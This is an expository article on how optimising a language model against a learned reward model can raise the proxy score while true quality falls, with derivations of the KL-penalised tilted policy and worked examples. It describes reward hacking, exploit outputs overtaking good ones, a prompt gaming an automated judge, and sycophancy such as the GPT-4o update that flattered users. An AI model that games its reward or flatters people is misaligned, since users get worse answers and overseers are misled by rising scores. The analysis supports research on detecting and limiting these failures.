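# Over-optimisation against a learned reward model, and how the temperature controls it

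## The policy, the learned scorer and the true objective

Over-optimisation is a failure that arises when developers train a language model against an imperfect measure of quality. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers collect human judgements of answers, train a second model to predict those judgements, and adjust the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it has made chatbots better to use. But the second model only approximates what people want, and if the adjustment goes far enough, its scores keep rising while the answers stop improving or get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, note that researchers had often seen this effect but had not measured it carefully because human labels are expensive.

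### The policy and its scorer

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible output and draws one from that distribution. The distribution is its *policy*, written π(y | x), where x is the prompt and y the output. Optimisation changes the policy, and we measure how far it has moved from the *reference policy*, π_ref, which is the model before optimisation began. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, π_ref is a GPT-3 model already fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations.

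The *true reward*, r(x, y), is the quality that people actually want from output y. It is an idealisation. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) notes that studies have to approximate it with expert review, independently written tests or another imperfect instrument, and asks them to state which one they used. Training instead uses a *proxy reward*, r̂(x, y), which comes from a learned *reward model*, or scorer.

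A scorer usually learns from comparisons. A person sees a prompt with two outputs and picks the better one; call the winner y_w and the loser y_l. The scorer is typically a language model with an extra component that turns its reading of a prompt and output into one number. To connect those numbers to the choices, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

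P(y_w beats y_l | x) = σ( r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two outputs have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead gives the higher-scored output a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scorer's weights to minimise the average of −log P over the choices people made. If the scorer puts the preferred output two points ahead, the loss for that comparison is 0.13. If it puts the preferred output two points behind, the loss is 2.13, and the correction to the weights is much larger.

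Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, and the comparisons don't determine where zero lies. They don't determine a common zero across prompts either, because a separate constant added for each prompt would also cancel. Gao and colleagues therefore shift every scorer so that outputs from the reference policy have an average score of zero.

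Comparisons also cover only the outputs that raters saw, so the score for any other output is an extrapolation. Suppose that longer answers were always better in the comparison data. The scorer may then keep raising the score as answers get longer, even when extra words no longer help. This example is hypothetical, but Gao and colleagues add that in other experiments they saw optimised policies write very long answers where people would have preferred a short one.

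Raters' choices also reflect the true reward imperfectly, because raters sometimes pick an output that merely looks right. Gao and colleagues cite a simulated robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to appear to grasp a ball. A scorer that predicted every rater's choice would reproduce the raters' mistake.

### How far the policy has moved

The usual measure of drift is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. For one prompt it is

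KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) · ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

and for a whole task one averages over prompts. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat.

Suppose a prompt has just two possible outputs, A and B, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. If optimisation moves the policy to 0.9 on A and 0.1 on B, the divergence is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161, or about 0.37 nats. Moving all the probability to A would raise it to ln 2, about 0.69 nats. The divergence is larger when the policy shifts to an output that was rare under the reference policy. If the reference policy had given A a probability of only 0.01, moving all the probability to A would produce a divergence of ln 100, about 4.6 nats.

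The divergence depends on the order of the two policies. Swapping them in the first calculation gives 0.51 instead of 0.37. If the optimised policy gives any probability to an output that has zero probability under the reference policy, the divergence is infinite. This seldom happens with language models because, as Wahi explains, a standard model without hard restrictions on decoding gives every finite sequence of tokens a nonzero probability.

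KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved, but not whether the move did any good. A policy can drift a long way in directions that affect neither reward. Gao and colleagues also note that a very small, well-aimed change could alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL.

### Two ways to optimise

*Reinforcement learning* changes the model's weights over many rounds. In each round, the policy generates outputs, the scorer rates them, and an update makes the highly rated ones more likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the common set-up, which subtracts a KL penalty from the score to discourage drift from the reference model.

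*Best-of-n* draws n outputs from the reference policy and returns the one the scorer rates highest, without changing the policy's weights. Raising n increases the optimisation pressure, because the selected output then comes from higher in the range of scores.

### Goodhart's law

Writers on over-optimisation almost always invoke Goodhart's law, named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England. The Reserve Bank of Australia traces the first reference to the law to his paper "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience", given at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. Central banks had begun to set policy by the growth of particular measures of money, chosen because they had tracked incomes and inflation most reliably, but those relationships then broke down. Goodhart generalised that a regularity observed in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure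 is placed upon it for control purposes". An unsigned blog post, *Goodhart's law* (2018), includes what appears to be his own recollection that he meant the remark as a joke and based it on limited observation, without deeper analysis.

The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article about audit in British universities. McIntyre (2000) records that she was following the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin.

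For a reward model, the regularity in Goodhart's law is the correlation between score and quality among ordinary outputs, and the pressure is optimisation. The law fits well enough, but it doesn't indicate how much pressure is too much. It also doesn't distinguish between the score becoming a worse measure of quality and quality itself falling, though the first can happen without the second.

### A gap and a fall

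Over-optimisation is a *fall* in the true reward while continued optimisation raises the proxy reward. In symbols, if a further step of optimisation takes the policy from π to π′, the average of the proxy reward r̂ is higher under π′ than under π, while the average of the true reward r is lower. A *gap* between the two rewards, meaning only that their values differ, is not over-optimisation.

Either can occur without the other, or move the opposite way. This table uses invented numbers to show how. Each entry gives a policy's average before and after some optimisation, and the gap is the proxy score minus the true score.

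| The scorer's error | Proxy reward | True reward | Gap | Over-optimisation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 5 to every output | 6 → 8 | 1 → 3 | 5 → 5 | No |
| Adds independent random noise | 0 → 4 | 0 → 2 | 0 → 2 | No |
| Gives credit for padding | 2 → 5 | 2 → 1 | 0 → 4 | Yes |
| Underrates the best output | 1 → 2 | 10 → 2 | −9 → 0 | Yes |

Wahi gives the example of a constant error. A scorer that adds the same amount to every true reward still ranks responses correctly, so selecting by its score is equivalent to selecting by the true reward, and best-of-n cannot make the results systematically worse, however large n is. Comparison data don't determine the constant, so the size of the raw gap between score and true reward can depend on an arbitrary choice of zero.

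The noise row follows a simple model in Gao and colleagues. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of proxy reward brings on average half a point of true reward. The other half is error that happens to raise the score. The gap between proxy and true reward therefore widens as optimisation continues, but the outputs keep getting better. Someone who stopped because the gap was widening would miss further improvement.

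In the last row, the gap between score and true quality closes completely while quality falls sharply. For example, the policy might start on an excellent output that the scorer wrongly rates at 1, then move to a mediocre one that it accurately rates at 2. An audit that compared scores with true quality at the end would find perfect agreement.

The literature is not consistent about this. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines reward hacking, the broader term for exploiting a flawed reward, as the existence of some case in which the proxy greatly overestimates the true reward. This definition depends only on the scorer, so almost any learned scorer would meet it before optimisation began. The scorer in the table's first row, which does no harm, would also meet it if the constant were large. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*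 (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between the proxy and true rewards the "proxy gap" and reserves "reward hacking" for optimisation that shifts probability towards outputs with a high proxy reward while degrading the true one. Gao and colleagues introduce over-optimisation as harm to the true objective, but they measure it partly by the gap when they compare policies of different sizes.

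In an intermediate case, the proxy rises but the true reward does not change. Wahi reports an example from a production system that optimised a prompt instead of a model's weights. A revised prompt used the vocabulary that an automated judge favoured, and the judge's pass rate for the system's stated reasons rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system's actual job was to find defects, and its precision at that did not change. The gain was spurious and could fairly be called hacking, but nothing measured there got worse.

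Over-optimisation is also easy to confuse with overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on fresh examples of the same task, measured by the same metric. In *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation*, a lecture for a post-training course, Lambert observes that an over-optimised model's responses to fresh prompts can also get higher ratings from the scorer. Held-out data therefore do not reveal the problem if the same scorer grades the responses. Lambert also says that optimising a proxy hard enough "always breaks it". That is a reasonable warning to practitioners but false as a general claim, since the scorer with the constant error is a counterexample.

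### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A commercial example is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing on 28 April. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains on a weighted mix of reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Testing missed the problem because offline evaluations generally looked good, the small group of users in a live trial seemed to like the model, and no deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly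 off, but OpenAI went with the users' response and later called that the wrong decision. OpenAI says its live trials use metrics that include thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, so they shared a weakness with the new reward. The episode is at best suggestive evidence of over-optimisation in the strict sense, because OpenAI changed the mix of rewards, whereas a clean case would apply more pressure to one fixed scorer. Lambert's summary, that the user-feedback signal "overpowered the primary rewards", is more definite than OpenAI's text, which also lists changes to memory and fresher data as possible contributors.

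### Notation

Throughout, β denotes the *temperature* and λ = 1/β the *pressure*. RLHF commonly maximises the objective that Wang and colleagues write, with β in the same role, as

average of r̂(x, y) under π − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The objective subtracts β points of score for each nat of KL divergence from π_ref. A high β keeps the policy near π_ref, and lowering it strengthens the optimisation. β is called a temperature because the optimal policy multiplies each output's reference probability by exp(r̂/β) and renormalises, so β divides the score much as temperature divides energy in statistical physics.

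Conventions differ between papers. In many, the exponential weight is exp(β r̂), so β is the pressure, and a value of 10 there is a temperature of 0.1 here. Gao and colleagues use β for a coefficient in a curve fitted to experimental results, and most of their reinforcement learning runs have no KL penalty. Wahi defines the gap as the proxy minus the true reward, while Wang and colleagues use the opposite sign. The temperature setting used when generating text with a language model is a separate quantity, which rescales the model's preferences over the next token and involves no scorer.

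## How the temperature reweights the policy

For each prompt, the objective above (average score minus β times the KL divergence) has exactly one best policy. Its formula follows from some algebra and the fact that KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

### The best policy at a given temperature

Fix one prompt and leave x out of the notation. The objective is

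J(π) = Σ_y π(y) · r̂(y) − β · Σ_y π(y) · ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

Since r̂(y) equals β · ln exp(r̂(y)/β), the two sums fit under a single logarithm:

J(π) = −β · Σ_y π(y) · ln( π(y) / [π_ref(y) · exp(r̂(y)/β)] )

This would be −β times a KL divergence if the quantities in square brackets added up to 1. They add up to

Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) · exp(r̂(y)/β)

and dividing them by Z gives a proper distribution, the *tilted policy*:

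π_β(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r̂(y)/β) / Z

Replacing the bracket with Z · π_β(y) and separating out Z leaves

J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_β)

The first term is the same for every π, and the second is negative unless π equals π_β. The tilted policy is therefore the only maximiser, and any other policy falls short of it by β · KL(π ‖ π_β). *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this proof. Zhao (2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier in *From Approximation to Emergence*.

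Physicists know this formula as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces it through control theory in the 2000s and remarks that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. He also states that the formula requires Z to be finite. Either a finite set of outputs or an upper limit on the scores guarantees this.

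Z cancels when we compare two outputs:

π_β(y₁) / π_β(y₂) = [ π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ] · exp( (r̂(y₁) − r̂(y₂)) / β )

A lead of β points thus multiplies one output's probability relative to the other's by e (about 2.72), and a lead of 3β points multiplies it by about 20. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change this ratio, so the arbitrary zero of the scale has no effect.

Errors in individual scores don't cancel. If the scorer overrates one output by half a point, that output's probability relative to the others is 1.6 times too high at β = 1 and 7.4 times too high at β = 0.25. Dong, Lee and colleagues (2026) bound the effect on the whole policy in *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching*, a paper on robot control. If no score is wrong by more than ε, the KL divergence between the policy tilted by the correct scores and the one tilted by the faulty scores is at most 2ε/β. They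 also bound the total variation, which is the largest difference between the two policies' probabilities for any set of outputs. This bound grows exponentially in ε/β, which they describe as exponential amplification of errors. But total variation can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative once ε/β passes about 0.55.

### From the reference policy to the top score

Suppose a prompt has three possible outputs, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the scorer rates them 0, 2 and 4. The table shows the tilted policy's rounded probabilities at several temperatures.

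| β | λ | A | B | C | Average score | Variance of score | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| → ∞ | 0 | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.739 | 0.201 | 0.061 | 0.64 | 1.36 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.426 | 0.315 | 0.259 | 1.66 | 2.63 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.025 | 0.138 | 0.837 | 3.62 | 0.81 | 3.67 |
| → 0 | → ∞ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4.61 |

As β grows, exp(r̂/β) approaches 1 for every output and the policy returns to π_ref. As β shrinks towards zero, all the probability moves to the output with the highest score. If several outputs tie for the highest score, they share the probability in the same proportions as under π_ref. The KL divergence from π_ref in this limit is minus the logarithm of the top-scoring outputs' combined probability under π_ref.

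As β approaches zero, C would still win even if the reference policy gave it one chance in a billion. A language model gives nearly every string some probability, so in this limit the best policy produces whatever string the scorer rates highest, however strange. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this *distribution collapse* and cite reports of less fluent and less varied text in tasks from translation to code generation. They point out that even if the scores captured human preferences perfectly, maximising them without a KL term would leave a model that could only produce its single best output.

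### How score and drift respond to pressure

To see what happens between the two limits, it is easier to work with the pressure, λ = 1/β. The logarithm of the tilted policy is

ln π_β(y) = ln π_ref(y) + λ · r̂(y) − ln Z

Now raise λ slightly. The first term on the right doesn't change, and the second changes at the rate r̂(y). The derivative of ln Z is Σ_y π_ref(y) · r̂(y) · exp(λ · r̂(y)) / Z, which is the average score under the tilted policy. Writing that average as E[r̂], we get

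d ln π_β(y) / dλ = r̂(y) − E[r̂]

Outputs that score above the current average gain probability, and those below it lose probability. The rate of change of π_β(y) itself is π_β(y) · (r̂(y) − E[r̂]). Multiplying that by r̂(y) and summing over outputs gives the first identity:

dE[r̂] / dλ = Var(r̂)

where the variance, like the average, is taken under the tilted policy.

For the KL divergence, average ln π_β(y) − ln π_ref(y) under the tilted policy. The result is KL(π_β ‖ π_ref) = λ · E[r̂] − ln Z. By the product rule, its derivative is E[r̂] + λ · Var(r̂) − E[r̂], which gives the second identity:

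dKL / dλ = λ · Var(r̂)

Dong and colleagues prove this by differentiating ln Z twice.

A variance can't be negative, so the average score never falls as the pressure rises, and it keeps rising as long as the policy still produces outputs with different scores. Someone who watches only this score will see steady progress at every temperature. For the true reward, the same calculation replaces the variance with the covariance between the true reward and the score. This covariance can be negative, so the true reward can fall as the pressure rises.

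The effect of extra pressure also depends on the current policy. In the table, the variance starts at 0.47, reaches its highest listed value of 2.63 at β = 1, where all three outputs are common, and falls to zero once C has all the probability. A small increase in pressure therefore changes the policy most around β = 1 and hardly changes it at either end.

Dividing the first identity by the second gives

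dE[r̂] / dKL = 1/λ = β

At temperature β, the last small amount of drift therefore raises the score at a rate of β points per nat. The objective also subtracts β points per nat of drift, so at the optimum a little more drift would add as much to the penalty as to the score. Near π_ref, raising the score takes very little drift, because λ is close to zero there, and each further nat adds less to the score than the one before.

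### The square-root relation

Suppose the scores of outputs drawn from π_ref follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. The tilt multiplies the density at score u, which is proportional to exp(−(u − μ)² / (2s²)), by exp(λu). Completing the square in the exponent gives another normal distribution with the same standard deviation and a mean of μ + λs². So the average score rises by

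gain = λs²

Because the variance remains s² at every pressure, the second identity integrates to

KL = λ²s² / 2

and eliminating λ gives

gain = s · √(2 · KL)

With s = 1, temperatures of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 produce gains of 1, 2 and 4 points and drifts of 0.5, 2 and 8 nats. Each halving of β doubles the gain and quadruples the drift. At β = 0.25 the average output scores four standard deviations above the reference average, a level that the reference policy would exceed about three times in 100,000 draws. A scorer trained on comparisons of ordinary outputs will have had almost no training examples that score so high.

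Part of this result holds even if the scores are not normally distributed. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) assumes only that the scores under π_ref are *sub-Gaussian* with parameter σ, which means their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The gain of any policy is then at most σ · √(2 · KL), whatever algorithm produced it.

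The bound follows quickly from the formula for J. No policy can exceed the maximum, β · ln Z, so dividing by β gives λ · E_π[r̂] − KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ ln Z for every policy π and every positive λ. Sub-Gaussian scores have ln Z ≤ λμ + λ²σ²/2, and it follows that

gain ≤ KL/λ + λσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2 · KL)/σ, where it equals σ · √(2 · KL). Mroueh notes that a better training algorithm can't exceed this limit, and that only heavier-tailed scores would allow more gain for the same drift.

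The parameter σ can be much larger than the standard deviation s. In the three-output example, s is 0.69. At β = 0.5 the drift is 3.67 nats, so s · √(2 · KL) is 1.9 points, but the actual gain is 3.4. The reference policy rarely produces the highest-scoring output, so s greatly understates how far optimisation can raise the average score.

Training runs have followed the square-root pattern. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence. Its explanation is that the starting policy had not been optimised for reward, so reward should change in proportion to any small change in the policy. The KL divergence grows with the square of that change, so reward should grow in proportion to its square root. The paper infers that the policy's change from its starting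 point stayed small for most of the training.

At low pressure the variance stays close to s², so the two identities give a gain of about λs² and a KL divergence of about λ²s²/2, whatever the shape of the score distribution. Plotted against the square root of the KL divergence, the gain is therefore close to a straight line with slope s√2. Normally distributed scores give exactly this line at every pressure, so a straight line doesn't by itself show that the policy changed only a little. The paper also suggests that the line might be an upper bound on reward, and Mroueh's theorem establishes a bound of that form for sub-Gaussian scores.

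### What a value of β means

The score enters the tilted policy only through the exponent r̂/β, so multiplying every score by c has the same effect as dividing β by c. We therefore can't infer the optimisation pressure on a model from β = 0.1 alone; we also need to know the scale of the scores.

When the scores are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the KL divergence is (s/β)²/2, so the drift depends only on the ratio of s to β. Suppose a team trains at β = 0.5 with a scorer whose standard deviation is 1, then switches to one whose standard deviation is 2 and keeps β the same. The drift rises from 2 nats to 8.

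Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a one-point lead in score means predicted odds of 2.72 to 1 in a comparison. At β = 1, the tilt multiplies the relative probability of two outputs by these odds. At β = 0.5 it multiplies by their square, and at β = 0.1 by their tenth power, which turns a one-point lead into a factor of about 22,000. A scorer trained on comparisons where raters nearly always agreed will still learn wider gaps than one trained on noisier judgements of the same outputs.

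The spread of scores also varies between prompts, so the same β produces different amounts of drift. At β = 0.5, a prompt whose outputs have scores with a standard deviation of 0.5 moves by 0.5 nats, while one with a standard deviation of 2 moves by 8 nats. The average, 4.25 nats, is far from both. Rescaling the scores to a standard spread over the whole training set would not change this sixteenfold ratio. A wide spread may also not reflect real differences in quality. If the scorer is erratic on some kind of prompt, its errors add to the variance and the policy drifts further on those prompts.

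### Penalties and budgets

Instead of choosing β, a developer can maximise the average score while keeping the KL divergence at or below some limit Δ. The solution is again a tilted policy. Because π_β maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence, any policy with a higher average score must also have a higher KL divergence. So π_β has the highest average score of any policy whose KL divergence is no larger than its own. Dymetman proves the converse, that no other policy reaches the same average score with as little KL divergence.

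The KL divergence rises steadily with λ, so each budget corresponds to one temperature, provided the budget is smaller than the drift of the β → 0 limit (4.61 nats in the three-output example). With normally distributed scores, the temperature that spends a budget of Δ is

β = s / √(2Δ)

For s = 1 and Δ = 2 this gives β = 0.5. For scores that are only sub-Gaussian, *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) finds that the upper bound on the penalised objective peaks at a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²), which is the formula for normal scores with σ in place of s. Because this is the peak of a bound, the KL divergence of the tilted policy can differ from it.

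With a single fixed scorer, then, a penalty and a budget produce the same policies, but they behave differently when the scorer changes. If all the scores are multiplied by ten, a fixed β = 0.5 permits 200 nats instead of 2, whereas a fixed budget of 2 nats raises β to 5 and leaves the policy unchanged. A budget is therefore easier to carry over from one scorer to another. It doesn't even out the drift across prompts, because the usual budget, as Mroueh writes it, limits the average KL divergence over all prompts. The solution uses the same β for every prompt, so prompts with widely spread scores still use most of the budget.

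*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that developers often combine the two approaches by adjusting β during training to hold the KL divergence near a target. Dong and colleagues do this for robot controllers, solving for the coefficient at each stage. On one simulated manipulation task, two methods with a fixed temperature fell from a success rate above 80% to nearly zero, while the method with a budget stayed stable. The result favours budgets, but the comparison isn't clean because the new method also changes how the penalty enters the sampling process.

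A penalty and a budget both measure drift from a particular reference policy, so a run that periodically replaces its reference with its current policy will accumulate optimisation pressure from round to round.

### The Bayesian reading

Bayesian inference multiplies a prior by the likelihood of some evidence and renormalises to get a posterior. The tilted policy has the same form. Korbak and colleagues treat π_ref as the prior, exp(r̂/β) as the evidence supplied by the scorer, and π_β as the posterior. Under this interpretation, the identity derived earlier describes training as *variational inference*, which approximates a posterior by adjusting a simpler distribution to minimise its KL divergence from the posterior. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) explains β in the same terms, with a strong penalty making the update from the prior modest.

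On this reading, a project can fail in two ways. The target π_β may be wrong because the scores don't capture what people want, or training may fail to reach the target. Over-optimisation begins with a wrong target, so a better training algorithm would only reach that wrong target more faithfully. In practice, training always misses its target to some degree. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, cautions that common training algorithms only approximate the ideal objective, and Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, say that assuming training ends at the tilted policy is a simplification. A run that stops early will usually have drifted less than its β would allow.

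Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They observe that maximising reward without a KL term makes the model degenerate, while methods that minimise a divergence without being reinforcement learning work well, and they conclude that the divergence must account for the success. This is a fair argument about what keeps text fluent and varied, but it is less helpful on over-optimisation, because the posterior is only as good as the evidence from the reward model. They also concede that their view offers little guidance on settings such as β, and they leave the square-root relation unexplained, although for the ideal policy it follows from the calculation above.

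The word "evidence" is also loose here, since exp(r̂/β) needn't be the probability of anything observed. Fan calls it a *pseudo-likelihood* for that reason. Halving β squares it, which is what a Bayesian would do after receiving the same evidence again from an independent source. But the scorer has produced only one score. At a pressure of ten, that score is weighted as if ten independent scorers had agreed on it, so any error in it also counts ten times.

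### The other temperature

The sampling temperature used when generating text reshapes π_ref itself. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, put it and β into one formula, in which each output's probability is proportional to

π_ref(y)^α · exp(r̂(y)/β)

The exponent α is one over the sampling temperature. Raising α without limit, with β fixed, concentrates the policy on the reference policy's most likely output, while lowering β shifts it toward the highest-scoring output. In the three-output example, a sampling temperature of 0.5 with no scorer squares the reference probabilities and renormalises them. A's share rises from 90% to 99%, and the average score falls from 0.22 to 0.02. Setting β to 0.5 instead gives C, the rarest output, a share of 84%.

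Text generators apply the sampling temperature T to one token at a time. This pushes the distribution in the same direction as raising the probability of each whole output to the power 1/T, but the result isn't exactly the same. The sampling temperature also interacts with β after training. If a model has reached π_β and someone samples whole outputs from it at temperature T, the distribution is proportional to π_ref(y)^(1/T) · exp(r̂(y)/(βT)). Sampling at T = 0.5 therefore sharpens the reference policy and doubles the weight on the learned reward, without running the reward model again.

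## When more pressure starts to lower the true reward

The true reward responds to pressure through its covariance with the score, which can start out positive and turn negative as the policy moves.

### The covariance identity

Multiplying the rate at which each output's probability changes, π_β(y) · (r̂(y) − E[r̂]), by the true reward r(y) and summing over outputs gives

dE[r] / dλ = E[r · r̂] − E[r] · E[r̂] = Cov(r, r̂)

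where every average is over outputs from the tilted policy at that pressure. The covariance is positive when outputs with above-average scores tend to have above-average true rewards as well. While that holds for the current policy, more pressure improves its outputs. The true reward levels off where the covariance reaches zero and falls where it is negative. Since the score is still rising there, a negative covariance means over-optimisation. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) gives the same condition for a related case, in which the tilt acts on a distribution of inputs and the decision rule stays fixed.

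Dividing by the identity for the score, dE[r̂]/dλ = Var(r̂), gives the exchange rate between the two rewards:

dE[r] / dE[r̂] = Cov(r, r̂) / Var(r̂)

This is the slope of the least-squares line that predicts true reward from score among the current policy's outputs. In the earlier model with independent, normally distributed noise, tilting shifts the averages but does not change the covariance or the variance. The slope therefore stays at one half at every pressure, and the true reward never starts to fall.

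For a task with many prompts, the rate of change is the average of the covariances *within* each prompt, so a correlation that pools outputs from different prompts can be misleading. Suppose an easy prompt has two outputs with scores of 5 and 6 and true rewards of 6 and 5, and a hard prompt has two with scores of 0 and 1 and true rewards of 1 and 0. The correlation across all four outputs is 0.92, because both the scores and the true rewards are higher on the easy prompt. But optimisation only chooses among outputs for the same prompt, where the output with the higher score always has the lower true reward, so any pressure lowers the true reward.

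### A worked example

Suppose the reference policy produces three kinds of output. Ordinary outputs have a probability of 0.9, and their score and true reward are both 0. Good outputs have a probability of 0.099, and their score and true reward are both 1. Exploits have a probability of 0.001, with a score of 2 but a true reward of −1. The table shows the tilted policy at several pressures, with rounded values.

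| λ | β | Ordinary | Good | Exploits | Proxy reward | True reward | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | → ∞ | 0.900 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.765 | 0.229 | 0.006 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.534 | 0.434 | 0.032 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.273 | 0.604 | 0.123 | 0.85 | 0.48 | −0.05 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.097 | 0.582 | 0.321 | 1.22 | 0.26 | −0.38 |
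| 5 | 0.2 | 0.024 | 0.391 | 0.586 | 1.56 | −0.19 | −0.48 |

The true reward peaks at about 0.49, at λ ≈ 2.84 (β ≈ 0.35). By λ = 5 it is well below its starting value, while the proxy has risen fifteenfold. The true reward rises by 0.12 between λ = 0 and λ = 1 and by 0.18 between λ = 1 and λ = 2, so the early gains do not indicate that a decline is coming.

At the peak, exploits make up only about 10% of outputs. To see why so few are enough, we can split the covariance into pairs of output kinds. Each pair contributes the product of its two probabilities, its difference in score and its difference in true reward:

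Cov(r, r̂) = P(ordinary) · P(good) − 2 · P(ordinary) · P(exploit) − 2 · P(good) · P(exploit)

The true reward increases only through replacing ordinary outputs with good ones, and this gain shrinks as the ordinary outputs run out. After that, most of the remaining gain in the learned reward has to come from replacing good outputs with exploits.

Exploits overtake good outputs when 0.001 · exp(2λ) equals 0.099 · exp(λ), which happens at λ = ln 99, or about 4.6. Making exploits ten times rarer delays this crossover by only ln 10 ≈ 2.3, to ln 990, or about 6.9. Because the tilt is exponential, the delay grows only with the logarithm of how much rarer the exploits are. The peak in true reward moves even less, from λ = 2.84 to 4.14, although it rises to 0.78.

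Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse a simpler case with one good output and a set of bad ones that the scorer overrates. The bad outputs have a total probability of ε under the reference policy and score γ points more than the good one. They make up half of the tilted policy's outputs at

λ = (1/γ) · ln( (1 − ε) / ε )

With γ = 1, this is 6.9 for ε = 0.001 and 13.8 for ε = 0.000001. Making bad outputs a thousand times rarer only doubles the pressure needed, and doubling γ would cancel that increase. In this model the covariance is negative from the start, because the scorer gives worse outputs higher scores. But while bad outputs are rare, the covariance is close to zero, so the true reward at first falls too slowly for anyone to notice.

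### Agreement on reference outputs

The scorer in the three-output example is excellent by the usual measures. Among reference outputs, its scores correlate at 0.95 with the true reward, and in sampled pairs with different true rewards, it gives the better output a higher score 99% of the time. These figures describe the covariance at λ = 0, so they guarantee only that the first small step of optimisation will help.

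Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove this limit for any bounded property of an output. If the property has a positive covariance with the score under the reference policy, then tilting makes it more common, or stronger, at every pressure up to some positive λ₀. The theorem doesn't say how large λ₀ is. They also give an exact formula for the total change at any pressure, which for the true reward reads

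E[r] under π_β − E[r] under π_ref = Cov_ref( r, exp(λ · r̂) ) / Z

The covariance on the right is under the reference policy, so in principle one could predict the whole curve from reference outputs. But the exponential puts enormous weight on outputs that a sample will probably miss. In the three-output example, a sample of 500 reference outputs has a 61% chance of containing no exploits. If such a sample contained the other outputs in their expected proportions, someone applying the formula to it would predict a true reward of 0.94 at λ = 5, when the actual value is −0.19.

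Shapira and colleagues mainly study sycophancy, defined as agreeing with a user's false belief. For a yes-or-no property like this, tilting raises the rate if the average of exp(λ · r̂) is higher among sycophantic answers than among answers that correct the user. At low pressure, this depends on which group has the higher average score, but at high pressure a few very high scores can decide the result. Suppose half of the reference policy's answers are sycophantic. All the corrections score 1, while 99% of the sycophantic answers score 0 and the other 1% score 4. The sycophantic answers average only 0.04, and their share falls from 50% to 36% at λ = 1 but reaches 81% at λ = 2.

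A developer who finds less sycophancy at moderate pressure therefore can't assume that the trend will continue. To know whether slightly more pressure will raise or lower the true reward, the developer has to measure the covariance on outputs from the current policy, which requires new estimates of those outputs' true quality.

### How many turning points

The true reward in the three-output example rises, turns once and falls. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, argue that a single turn is the most that can happen under broad conditions. They consider a family of policies with one parameter θ, which might be the pressure or the n in best-of-n, and describe each output by its proxy score x. Their theorem assumes that

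- for any two settings of θ, the ratio of the probability density at the higher setting to the density at the lower one strictly increases with x;
- the derivative of the log density with respect to θ is continuous in x and strictly increases with x;
- the true reward is bounded, non-negative and not zero everywhere.

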